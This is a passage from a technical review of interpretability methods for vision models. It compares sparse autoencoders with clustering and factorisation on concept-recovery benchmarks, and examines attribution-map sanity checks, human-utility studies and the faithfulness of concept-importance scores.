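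The studies also worked at very different levels of sparsity. Codes with 2,000 entries that are 90% zeros have about 200 active atoms, for activations of 768 numbers. Stevens and colleagues' SAEs used 64 and 6.5 atoms for activations of 1,024 numbers. Much of the difference between an $R^2$ of 0.90 and one of 0.54 could come from this alone. When Stevens and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on the final layer of a smaller DINOv3 model, the one they selected used about 90 atoms and had an error of 0.359, half that of the sparser SAE in the table. (Smaller models are also easier to reconstruct, so L0 explains only part of this drop.)

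The type of SAE also matters. Stevens and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty, and in *Archetypal SAE* the L1 version explained about 6 percentage points less of the variation than TopK did. A ReLU SAE can also lose accuracy through its encoder, which Choi and colleagues measured on synthetic data with 3,072 known atoms. When they kept a trained SAE's dictionary fixed and searched for better codes, $R^2$ rose from 0.66 to 0.89, so the atoms could reconstruct the data much better than the encoder's codes allowed. Training time may have added to the difference, since Fel and colleagues' SAEs for DINOv2 processed more than 100 times as many patches.

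These explanations are plausible, but neither study can confirm them. Confirming them would require fitting PCA, K-means, a well-trained sparse factorisation and a TopK SAE to the same activations and comparing their error at the same L0.

Stevens and colleagues selected the SAEs in the DINOv3 table by how well single latents predicted labelled categories in a separate set of images, so these were also not the SAEs with the lowest error. The Matryoshka SAE selected this way had a higher error than K-means, but its latents matched the categories far better. Stevens and colleagues conclude that error and L0 measure how well a dictionary compresses activations, not whether its latents correspond to concepts.

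## Recovery of labelled concepts withheld from training

A rediscovery test checks whether a dictionary learned without labels recovers concepts that people have already labelled. It is the most direct comparison available between SAEs and clustering. K-means clusters, principal components and SAE latents each assign a number to every patch, so the same labels can be used to score them all on the same task. The test does not require anyone to judge whether a row of images looks meaningful, and it does not reward a method for compressing activations well.

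### One latent per class

Beattie and colleagues ran the test on ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 kinds of object and surface outlined by hand, including people, roads and toilets. (They count 151 classes, presumably because they include unlabelled regions.) They learned each dictionary from ImageNet patches, using activations from DINOv3 ViT-L/16, the largest of the three DINOv3 models they studied. They then passed the ADE20K photographs through the same model and used each finished dictionary to compute a code for every patch.

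For each latent and each class, they fitted a probe, a small classifier that predicts from that latent alone whether a patch belongs to the class. If $z_i$ is the latent's value, the predicted probability is

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w z_i + b)}}$$

so fitting a probe means choosing two numbers, $w$ and $b$. An SAE with 16,384 latents needs about 2.5 million of these probes. For each class, the team kept the latent whose probe had the lowest loss. A probe that combined many latents would be more accurate, but a researcher browsing a dictionary looks at one latent at a time, so the test requires a single latent to be enough.

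Average precision (AP) measures how well a probe ranks the patches. Sort all the validation patches from the highest $q$ to the lowest. At position $n$ in this ranking, the precision $p_n$ is the share of patches so far that belong to the class, and the recall $r_n$ is the share of the class's patches that have appeared so far. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (r_n - r_{n-1})\,p_n$$

Average precision (AP) is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the class's share of all patches for a random one. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. Coverage is the share of classes for which some latent reaches an AP of 0.3. This threshold is lenient, since a latent passes if it ranks 30% of a class's patches ahead of everything else and the rest at random.

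The other two scores are probe $R$ and purity. Probe $R$ is one minus the ratio of the probe's loss to the loss of a probe that uses only the class's frequency, so 0 means the latent doesn't improve the prediction. Purity is the share of the 16 patches that activate a latent most that have the same label.

| Method | L0 | Probe $R$ | mAP | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.795 | 0.026 |
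| PCA | 256 | 0.259 | 0.093 | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| ReLU SAE | 379 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 0.403 | 0.319 | 0.809 | 0.450 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 0.479 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.576 |

In numbers of classes, K-means recovered 4 of the 151, PCA and Semi-NMF 12 each, the plain ReLU SAE 40, and the best SAE 87. (The paper also gives the Matryoshka SAE's coverage as 0.405 in one place. No whole number of classes out of 151 produces that figure, while 68 produces 0.450, so it is probably a misprint.)

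These figures come from an October 2026 revision of the paper. An earlier version used a plain SAE with an L0 of 64, which had a mAP of 0.313 and a coverage of 0.417. The Matryoshka SAE's coverage is only 3.3 percentage points higher than the earlier plain SAE's (the 7.9% relative gain reported in that version), but almost 19 points higher than the revised one's. The benefit of the Matryoshka structure is therefore uncertain, but either plain SAE recovers at least three times as many classes as any of the older methods. The revision also weakens the earlier finding that SAEs have no advantage in reconstruction, because the TopK SAE has a lower error than PCA while using a quarter as many active atoms.

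### Whether the older methods had a fair chance

K-means did badly on every score except purity, where it beat both the plain SAE and the TopK version. Its clusters are mostly clean, but to do well on the other scores, a cluster must also contain a large part of its class. Because a patch is either in a cluster or outside it, a cluster's AP for a rare class is approximately $r \times p$, where $r$ is the share of the class's patches that are in the cluster and $p$ is the share of the cluster's patches that belong to the class.

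Suppose the toilet patches fall into ten equal clusters that contain nothing else. Each cluster has perfect purity but an AP of only about 0.1, so toilets count as missed. Classes could easily be split this way, since there are 16,384 clusters and 151 classes. If the best clusters are about as pure as K-means clusters in general, a mAP of 0.031 would mean they hold only about 4% of their class's patches.

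Splitting can't be the whole explanation. The cluster that best predicted "person" was active on roads, whereas a cluster formed by splitting the class should still show people. SAEs can also split concepts, and these had as many latents as K-means had clusters. But in an SAE, unlike in K-means, a patch can activate a broad latent and several narrow ones at once, so the broad latent can remain when a concept is split. The Matryoshka SAE uses only 6.5 latents per patch, not many more than K-means, but its mAP is ten times as high.

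The test favours dictionaries whose concepts are about as broad as ADE20K's classes. A latent for the rim of a toilet seat would score poorly on "toilet", even if it responded to nothing else. For finding a small difference between two subspecies, such narrow latents may be the useful ones, and a low mAP doesn't count against them.

PCA and Semi-NMF have a different handicap because they offered few candidates for the best match to each class. PCA is limited to 1,024 components here, and the version in the table has 256. Semi-NMF also has 256 active atoms per patch, which suggests a dictionary of about that size with no real sparsity. The plain SAE had 64 times as many latents as PCA had components.

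A larger pool of latents raises the best match score even if training has achieved nothing. Klotz and colleagues observed this in their matching experiments and corrected for it by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Luck alone is unlikely to produce an AP of 0.3 on a class that covers a small share of the patches, but a random direction in activation space can do better than chance because the activations already separate many kinds of object.

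In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baselines in which either the directions of the atoms or the pattern of active latents was fixed at random values. On sparse probing, which predicts labels from a few latents, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. Beattie and colleagues report no such baseline, so it isn't known how much of the SAE's 0.224 or 0.389 depends on having learned the right atoms.

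The most important missing baseline is again a large sparse dictionary learned without an autoencoder. A K-SVD or ConSDL dictionary with 16,384 atoms would have both enough candidates and graded codes.

Two easy additions would make the comparison with K-means fairer. The first is to run K-means with a range of cluster counts, from a few hundred upwards, since larger clusters would raise recall but lower purity. The second is to replace cluster membership with a graded score. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes K-means with 1,000 clusters among its concept extractors and scores patches by their dot product with a concept's vector.

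The last is to let several clusters represent one class. Klotz and colleagues do this for SAE latents with a greedy procedure. It picks the latent that best matches a label, sets aside the examples that latent covers, and repeats this on the rest until adding another latent no longer improves the match. Applied to the ten toilet clusters, it would merge them into one class. If K-means did as well as the SAE under this rule, its failure would be mostly due to splitting classes across clusters.

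CRAFT is harder to include because it works class by class. A newer method of the same kind, *FACE* (2025), takes at least 1,000 correctly classified images per ImageNet class and factorises their crops into 25 concepts. All 1,000 classes would yield 25,000 atoms, so a pooled dictionary could at least match the SAE in size, but building it would use ImageNet's labels.

Direct comparisons from 2026 do little to settle the matter. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) compares an SAE with bisecting K-means, which builds clusters by repeatedly splitting one in two. For the ImageNet class "grasshopper", the K-means concepts looked easier to label. This example covers only one class and has no scores, and clean clusters can be easy to interpret even when they recover few whole classes.

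Beattie and colleagues also used the labels of ADE20K's training images to choose a DINOv3 layer for each method and an SAE from those trained with 24 combinations of learning rate and sparsity penalty. They tried one cluster count for k-means and six sizes for PCA. A researcher without labels could not select a dictionary this way, so the scores somewhat overstate how well the methods would discover concepts in practice, probably most of all for the SAEs.

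### Patches that miss part of an object

Every score except purity requires a latent to respond across a class's patches, a requirement that may be too strict for any method. Goldberg and colleagues measured how strongly patches align with concept vectors on OpenSurfaces, a dataset of labelled surfaces. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches that showed a concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one patch above that level.

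A latent that responds to one or two patches of every toilet would therefore have a low AP in the ADE20K test, but a researcher could still use it to reliably identify pictures that contain toilets. Goldberg and colleagues found that using only the strongest patches to decide whether an image contains a concept improved F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by up to 14 points over other methods. Repeating the ADE20K test on whole images instead of patches would show whether the older methods miss classes altogether or only miss parts of each object. K-means might improve the most, because a small cluster could still include a patch or two from many images.

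### Model, size and layer

The choice of vision model affects recovery as much as the choice of dictionary. Beattie and colleagues trained the same kind of Matryoshka TopK SAE on Perception Encoder, a model of similar size that learned from images paired with text. Its activations were easier to reconstruct than DINOv3's, but the SAE's mAP was only 0.110 and its coverage 0.092, close to what PCA achieved on DINOv3. The team suggests that self-supervised training, which uses images alone, produces activations that suit sparse dictionaries better. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two models, which differ in many ways besides their training objective.

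Larger DINOv3 models also gave better results. The table shows Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents, each trained on the final layer.

| Model | Parameters | L0 | mAP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 22 million | 95.1 | 0.203 | 0.245 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 89.9 | 0.312 | 0.430 |
| ViT-L/16 | 303 million | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.450 |

The comparison between the small and medium models is reasonably clean because their SAEs use similar numbers of latents. The comparison between the medium and large models is less clean because L0 falls to a fourteenth of its previous value, while mAP rises by only 0.007. The large model might have gained more with a denser code, or the sparser code might itself have produced cleaner latents. All three models are distilled from one larger model, meaning that they learned to imitate its outputs, and Beattie and colleagues conjecture that they contain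 the same concepts. If so, model size affects how easily an SAE can separate the concepts, but not which concepts the model contains.

Later layers gave better recovery in all three models, even though they were harder to reconstruct. In the large model, mAP rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24. Layer 18 scored lower than layer 16, but its L0 was 12, compared with 92 for layer 16, so differences in sparsity complicate this comparison too. The trend may also depend on the labels, because ADE20K's classes are mostly whole objects, which later layers tend to represent. When the team ranked latents by how well they separated mimic butterflies, which differ in small wing details, layer 22 did better than layer 24.

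### Fish anatomy and rare concepts

Everyday objects are an easy target because ImageNet contains so many of them. Beattie and colleagues ran a more specialised test on FishVista, a collection of fish photographs. They trained a Matryoshka TopK SAE on DINOv3 activations from 56,300 images and tested it on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. The mAP was 0.543, and seven of the ten parts reached the 0.3 threshold. (The earlier version of the paper reported 0.610 and nine parts.) Individual latents picked out the head, the dorsal fin and the eye, although the SAE was trained without part labels.

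A typical fish body part probably covers a larger share of the patches than a typical ADE20K class, and this alone raises AP, so the higher mAP does not mean that fish anatomy is easier to recover than furniture. Purity was much lower for fish, at 0.501 compared with 0.788. The team reports no K-means, PCA or Semi-NMF results for fish, so the experiment shows that an SAE can find anatomical parts, but not whether clustering would have found them too.

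The SAE recovered common parts better than rare ones. This is partly because AP is lower for rarer parts, even when a latent distinguishes them from other patches equally well. For example, suppose a latent responds to 80% of a part's patches and 1% of all others. If the part covers a tenth of all patches, about 90% of the latent's responses are correct and its AP is about 0.7. If the part covers one patch in a thousand, only about 7% are correct and the AP is about 0.06. A measure that doesn't depend on how common the part is, such as the chance that the latent responds more strongly to a random patch of the part than to a random other patch, would show how much of the pattern remains.

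SAEs probably miss some withheld concepts because those concepts are rare, since an atom for a rare pattern does little to reduce average reconstruction error. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of rarity on synthetic data, comparing equal atom frequencies with increasingly long-tailed ones, in which a few atoms are common and most are rare. The SAEs recovered fewer of the true atoms as the imbalance grew, and fewer still when the true dictionary was also large. ConSDL recovered nearly all the true atoms in all 16 settings, which suggests that the problem lies partly in how SAEs learn and not only in a shortage of examples. Real activations are messier than this synthetic data, in which each atom was active independently of the others.

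A part can be rare in these pictures because it is small or because few species have it. An eye appears on almost every fish but fills only a patch or two, while another part may be large but present in few species. More photographs would supply more examples of both, but a part so small that it shares its patch with the surrounding skin would need a finer grid of patches. Beattie and colleagues suggest more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms for rare structures. Targeted sampling requires some idea of what to look for, which a researcher looking for an unknown trait may not have.

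### From known concepts to unknown ones

The rediscovery test measures how many known concepts a dictionary contains, not how many of its latents represent anything meaningful. On ADE20K, at most 151 latents can be the best match for a class, which is less than 1% of the dictionary. An unmatched latent might represent an uncatalogued pattern, part of a familiar object or a blend of two objects, or it might be an artifact of training. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases.

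Synthetic data can be used to check the remaining latents, because every true feature is known. Korznikov and colleagues found that three of the four SAE types they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Choi and colleagues recovered far more in their easier settings, which had smaller dictionaries and evenly distributed atoms, but they note that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model. The share of genuine concepts among DINOv3's 16,384 latents could therefore be high or low.

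Labelled concepts are also an unrepresentative sample of all concepts. People label things that are common, easy to see and useful to name, and the fish results suggest that at least the common ones are easier for an SAE to find. A trait that biologists have overlooked for decades is likely to be small, faint or rare, so the recovery of 87 classes of everyday object is weak evidence that an SAE would find it.

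A latent can match a label well without representing the labelled concept. Toilets usually stand near tiled walls, so a latent for bathroom tiles could score respectably on "toilet", particularly when the threshold is only 0.3. Klotz and colleagues note more generally that a latent may match a label because of background cues or things that tend to occur together. With a known class, someone can look at the top patches and notice the tiles, but an unknown trait has no label to compare the latent with, so a researcher could easily describe the background as the discovery.

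Retraining the SAE gives some evidence about whether unlabelled latents are genuine. In the synthetic experiments of Choi and colleagues, methods and settings that produced more repeatable dictionaries also tended to recover the true atoms better, with a correlation of 0.90. This correlation concerns whole dictionaries, so it doesn't establish that any particular recurring atom is genuine. Beattie and colleagues describe the latents their method surfaces as only possibly interesting and say experts must validate them. They leave the discovery of previously unknown phenomena to future work.

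## Comparison with attribution maps

An attribution map shows where in an image the evidence for one output lies, while a dictionary lists the patterns the activations contain, whether or not they affect that output. For example, a dictionary may include an atom for a dog's pointed ears even if the classifier ignores ears. Explaining a decision with a dictionary therefore also requires measuring how much each concept contributed, which is itself a form of attribution.

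### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this in two ways. The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. A map useful for debugging should change a great deal, because randomising the weights removes what the network learned. The second test trains a network on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy. This network has only memorised its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

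The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, Integrated Gradients, sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and also scales them by the pixels. Randomising just the top layers brought the rank correlation between the old and new maps to about zero. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several more blocks of layers were randomised, because the pixels show through whatever the gradient is. Someone judging by eye could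 have accepted a random network's map as an explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. It uses pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed the check. In a photograph of a single bird, however, a trained and a random network may both produce maps that trace the bird because there is little else to trace. The reply weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but not the warning about judging maps by eye.

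Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new architecture and reports that the maps change substantially when the weights are random. Passing is a minimum requirement, since a map of pure noise would pass too. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran a similar check on their own method and found that, with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" reflected mostly colour. This result is reassuring, but it covers one class and relies on the visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues distrust.

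Deletion and insertion tests measure more directly whether a map reflects the model. Deletion removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the class score falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested a vision transformer on 2,000 images and found that the area under the insertion curve was 0.20 higher for the maps than for a random order, so the maps contain information about what the network uses. However, a random order is easy to beat, because scattered pixels don't form any recognisable part of an object, whereas most maps reveal connected regions. A half-erased image is also unlike the training images, so the score may fall for that reason alone.

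### Whether maps help people predict a classifier

A faithful map may still be of no use to the person reading it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 online participants to find out whether maps help people anticipate what a classifier will do. Each participant saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each. They then had to predict the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the whole procedure twice. One group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier. The measure, called utility, is

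$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations}}{\text{average accuracy without explanations}}$$

so a value above 1 means that the explanations helped.

The first of three tasks used a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background, and participants had to discover this bias. The second used leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, half the predictions shown were wrong, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict the classifier's output.

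Fel and colleagues later followed the same procedure with ACE and CRAFT. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
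| Occlusion (covers one patch at a time) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Attribution maps helped on two of the three tasks. On the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation, as were Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaf task. None of the maps helped on the fox task. The best method also varied by task. Saliency was among the least useful maps for the huskies but among the most useful for the leaves.

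Colin and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict which maps help. Deletion scores were only weakly related to utility, and the relation was, if anything, negative. The similarity of the regions that a map highlights in the two classes predicted utility better. Maps tended not to help when those regions looked alike, as they did in the fox pictures. They concluded that readers of such maps know where to look but not what to look for.

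Other studies collect people's opinions of attribution maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated 60 image-map pairs on whether the map contained enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings can't show whether the students understood the classifier, since a misleading map can also inspire trust.

### CRAFT against the maps

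In CRAFT's husky experiment, participants who saw its concepts and their maps correctly predicted the classifier's output about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 62% for those who saw no explanation. Concept explanations may be particularly good at revealing a background bias like this one, because a row of snowy crops shows almost directly that the classifier relies on snow.

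The evidence from the leaves is much weaker. CRAFT's average accuracy was only about 1.3 percentage points higher than Saliency's. With roughly 30 people per group making 21 predictions each, sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. The results table gives no margins of error.

The comparison also spans two studies. CRAFT's table repeats the scores for the maps and the baseline from the earlier experiment. Only the groups for ACE and the two versions of CRAFT were new, with 22 to 32 people each. Nobody assigned participants at random to maps or concepts, so differences between the two pools of online workers could have affected the results. Such differences are unlikely to explain the 12-point lead on the huskies, but they could easily explain the lead on the leaves.

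The version of CRAFT without maps is the fairest test of whether showing concepts is more useful than showing locations. It scored 1.38 on the huskies, against 1.34 for Grad-CAM, and 1.12 on the leaves, against 1.13 for Saliency, so a list of concepts was about as useful as a good map on these tasks. The large gain on the huskies came from combining the two.

In the fox results, CRAFT and ACE both scored below 1 and below nearly all the maps. This is a problem for the explanation that maps fail only because they don't show what to look for, since concept explanations should then have helped. CRAFT's concepts may have been too broad to capture the small differences between foxes, or the extra material may have distracted people. Colin and colleagues also describe another team's experiment, in which participants had to identify the features that biased a classifier trained on synthetic images.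 Concept-based explanations did not help there either.

In a separate experiment with 73 volunteers, Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's recursive step makes concepts more coherent. In each trial, volunteers saw five crops and had to pick out the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70% of the time for ordinary concepts and 75% for sub-concepts, but the difference was not significant. Laypeople found it 61% and 67% of the time, a barely significant difference. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or with its parent, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four. These results are evidence that people can see what a concept's crops have in common, but the experiment did not include attribution maps.

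None of these experiments used an SAE. CRAFT ranks 25 NMF concepts per class for the reader, but an SAE's dictionary is much larger, so someone would first have to select the relevant latents, and a poor selection could cancel any benefit. It is also unknown whether people learn as much from an SAE's latents, which may change between training runs, as from NMF's more repeatable concepts. Models such as DINOv3 are harder to test this way, because without an added classifier they make no class prediction for participants to anticipate. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test SAE explanations directly against attribution maps, so the claim that SAEs explain decisions better than maps has only indirect support.

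### Attribution over the code

Concept methods still need attribution. CRAFT uses it to rank the concepts and to draw a map for each one. Drawing these maps requires the gradient of a concept's amount with respect to the pixels. NMF finds that amount by solving an optimisation problem, so Fel and colleagues had to work out how the solution changes when the activation changes. An SAE's encoder is a single formula, so its gradient is much easier to compute.

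In the 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues showed that ranking concepts is the same problem as ranking pixels, with the entries of the code $z$ in place of the pixels. Let $g$ be the part of the network after the chosen layer, so that $g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}z)$ is its output for the rebuilt activation. Concept importance measures how this output responds to changes in each $z_i$. This measure is needed because a dictionary is trained to reconstruct activations, and an atom that helps with reconstruction may not affect the prediction. For example, a grass atom might help rebuild the activation for a St Bernard on a lawn even if the grass has no effect on the classifier's output.

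TCAV, which ACE and ICE use, relies on the gradient of the output along each atom $d_i$:

$$\frac{\partial g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}z)}{\partial z_i} = \nabla g \cdot d_i$$

The TCAV score counts the images for which the derivative of the class score along the concept direction is positive, and ignores the size of the effect. A concept that barely raises the class score on every image therefore gets a higher TCAV score than one that raises it strongly on most images. Gradients of large networks are also noisy, especially far from the output.

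CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which involve larger changes. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the output. After many repetitions, the total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{m_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathbb{V}_{m_i}\!\left(g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}(z\odot m)) \mid m_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathbb{V}\!\left(g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}(z\odot m))\right)}$$

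where $m$ contains the random multipliers, $m_{\sim i}$ all of them except the $i$-th, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept stays fixed. The index thus includes effects that concept $i$ has only in combination with others. Because it is based on variance, it has no sign, so a concept that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

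Fel and colleagues also adapted three tests of faithfulness from pixels to concepts. C-Deletion sets the most important entries of the code to zero, one after another, and measures the area under the curve of the output. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. C-Insertion starts from an empty code and rewards a ranking under which the output rises quickly. C-μFidelity removes random groups $G$ of concepts, all of the same size, and computes the correlation between their total importance and the drop in output:

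$$\rho_G\!\left(\sum_{i\in G}\varphi_i(z),\;\; g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}z)-g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}z_{-G})\right)$$

Here $\varphi_i(z)$ is the importance of concept $i$, and $z_{-G}$ is the code with group $G$ set to zero. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues had already compared Sobol indices with TCAV scores for ranking concepts, using concept deletion and insertion on 100,000 ImageNet images with five random seeds. Sobol indices did better for NMF, PCA and two other factorisations.

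Importance scores for single images can show that the ranking of concepts varies within a class. For "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. Where the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. The classifier also misclassified an orange as a lemon. A heat map would have highlighted the orange, while the concept scores pointed to the texture of its peel as the likely reason for the error.

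### Exact scores at the last layer

Most of the difficulty in measuring importance disappears at the penultimate layer, where only a linear step remains. This step, called the head, multiplies the activation by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant $\beta$ to give the logit, the class score before its conversion to a probability:

$$g(\mathbf{D}^{\top}z) = \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \beta$$

Each concept contributes exactly $z_i(w\cdot d_i)$ to the logit, and no concept changes the effect of another. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, therefore lowers the logit as fast as possible at every step and gives the best C-Deletion score. Removing a group of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions, so these contributions also have a perfect C-μFidelity of 1.

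Fel and colleagues proved that four methods are optimal here on all three tests: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over random masks. All four reduce to the contribution, apart from a positive factor and a constant that don't affect the result. The plain gradient is not among them because it gives $w\cdot d_i$ without the amount $z_i$, so it can rank a concept highly in an image that doesn't contain it. TCAV loses even more information. The gradient is the same for every image, so each concept's TCAV score for the logit is either 0 or 1.

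The worked example shows what these optimal scores leave undecided. Suppose the head for "shovel" has weights $(0.5,1)$ and no constant. The activation $(1.6,0.8)$ gives a logit of $0.8+0.8=1.6$. One unit of fabric adds 0.5 to the logit, one unit of snow adds 1, and one unit of ski trousers adds 1.1. The activation's two exact codes divide the same logit differently:

| Code | Fabric | Snow | Ski trousers | Logit |
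|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,1)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| $(1.6,0.8,0)$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

With the first code, ski trousers are the main reason for the answer "shovel". With the second, they contribute nothing, and snow matters as much as fabric. Both sets of scores are exact and have a perfect C-μFidelity. The first code does better on C-Deletion because removing its top concept reduces the logit to 0.5 instead of 0.8, but this only means that the first code concentrates the logit in one concept. The head multiplies two numbers by two weights, which gives no reason to choose either description over the other. An L1 penalty would select the first code, so the importance of ski trousers would come from how the SAE was trained and not from the classifier.

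Something similar can happen with trained SAEs. Fel and colleagues found a "rabbit" concept in one run that they could not match in a second. Even an accurate importance score for that concept would not show that the network itself relies on it.

### Objections to the deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests for concepts altogether. Their first objection is that it is unclear how to delete one concept without affecting others. The example illustrates this. Setting ski trousers to zero in the first code removes $(0.6,0.8)$ from the activation, which includes everything the second code attributes to snow. Their second objection is that the altered activation may be unlike any that the network produces for a real image, in which case its output may be meaningless. (At a linear head the output is still predictable,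 so this matters more in earlier layers.)

They also criticise tests that rebuild the activation from the concepts and check whether the network still gives the same answer. A sound measure should show lower faithfulness as random concepts replace the real ones, but the earlier measures they tried did not do so consistently. Enough random directions can rebuild an activation well, which may explain this result. In two dimensions, for example, any two directions that aren't parallel can rebuild it exactly if the codes may be negative.

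The paper's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the network's output from a simple linear combination of concepts and importance scores, then compares this with the actual output for every class. It passed the check with random concepts and rated many visually compelling concept explanations as unfaithful. SURF addresses weaknesses of the older tests, but it cannot distinguish the two codes in the example. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so with the right importance scores both predict the correct logit for every class.

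### The part that the dictionary leaves out

So far the example has assumed perfect reconstruction. In practice, an activation is the sum of a rebuilt part and a remainder, $a=\hat a+r$, and at a linear head the true logit is

$$w\cdot a+\beta = (w\cdot\hat a+\beta) + w\cdot r$$

Concept importance, C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity all use the output for $\hat a$. The last term never enters, however large it is.

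Matching pursuit leaves such a remainder on the example activation if it selects ski trousers first. Its code is then $(0.64,0,1.6)$, which rebuilds the activation as $(1.6,1.28)$. The squared error is only about 7% of the activation's squared length, but the logit for the rebuilt activation is 2.08, 30% higher than the true 1.6. The importance scores are 1.76 for ski trousers and 0.32 for fabric. Their C-μFidelity is still perfect, but they exactly explain the logit of 2.08 rather than the network's actual output of 1.6.

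Reconstruction error alone does not measure the remainder's effect on the logit, because that effect also depends on the remainder's direction. A remainder perpendicular to $w$ leaves the logit unchanged, whatever its length. The remainder can also contain a rare concept for which the dictionary has no atom. If the classifier relies on that concept, ranking the existing atoms will not identify it.

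A simple safeguard is to report the difference between the true and rebuilt logits next to any importance scores. According to Kumar and Ahuja, the evaluation that accompanied ICE includes a measure of this kind, which divides the absolute difference by the size of the true logit and gives 0.3 here. Pixel attribution on the original network avoids this particular error because it never replaces the activation with an approximation.

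## Human ratings, automatic scores and edited images

People usually work out what a latent means from the images that activate it most. If those images all show tennis, the latent could stand for a ball, a racket, a court or the whole scene. Klotz and colleagues found that the latent that best matched the label "sports ball" had four tennis pictures as its top images, one of which showed no ball. Even an exact importance score for this latent could mislead a reader into concluding that the model relies on balls.

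Marking the patches where a latent is active doesn't always show what it represents. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a latent labelled "dog" may depend on the whole animal or only on its fur. They separate the two cases by taking two crops of one image, shifted by a single patch, and comparing the latent's activation maps over the patches both crops share. The pixels there are identical, so only the surroundings and the position in the frame differ. Their score is the average distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal, over the latent's top five images. The activation of a latent for fur should stay in place, giving a low score. In three CLIP models, most latents had low scores, but a distinct set had high ones. The location of a high-scoring latent's activation is poor evidence of its meaning,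 since shifting the crop by one patch can move the activation elsewhere.

Researchers have therefore looked for tests beyond inspecting the images that activate a latent most strongly. Some compute a score from the images or have a language model predict the latent's activity. Others compare latents with human labels, edit a picture to see whether the latent's activity changes, or edit the latent to see how the model's output changes.

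### How similar the top images are

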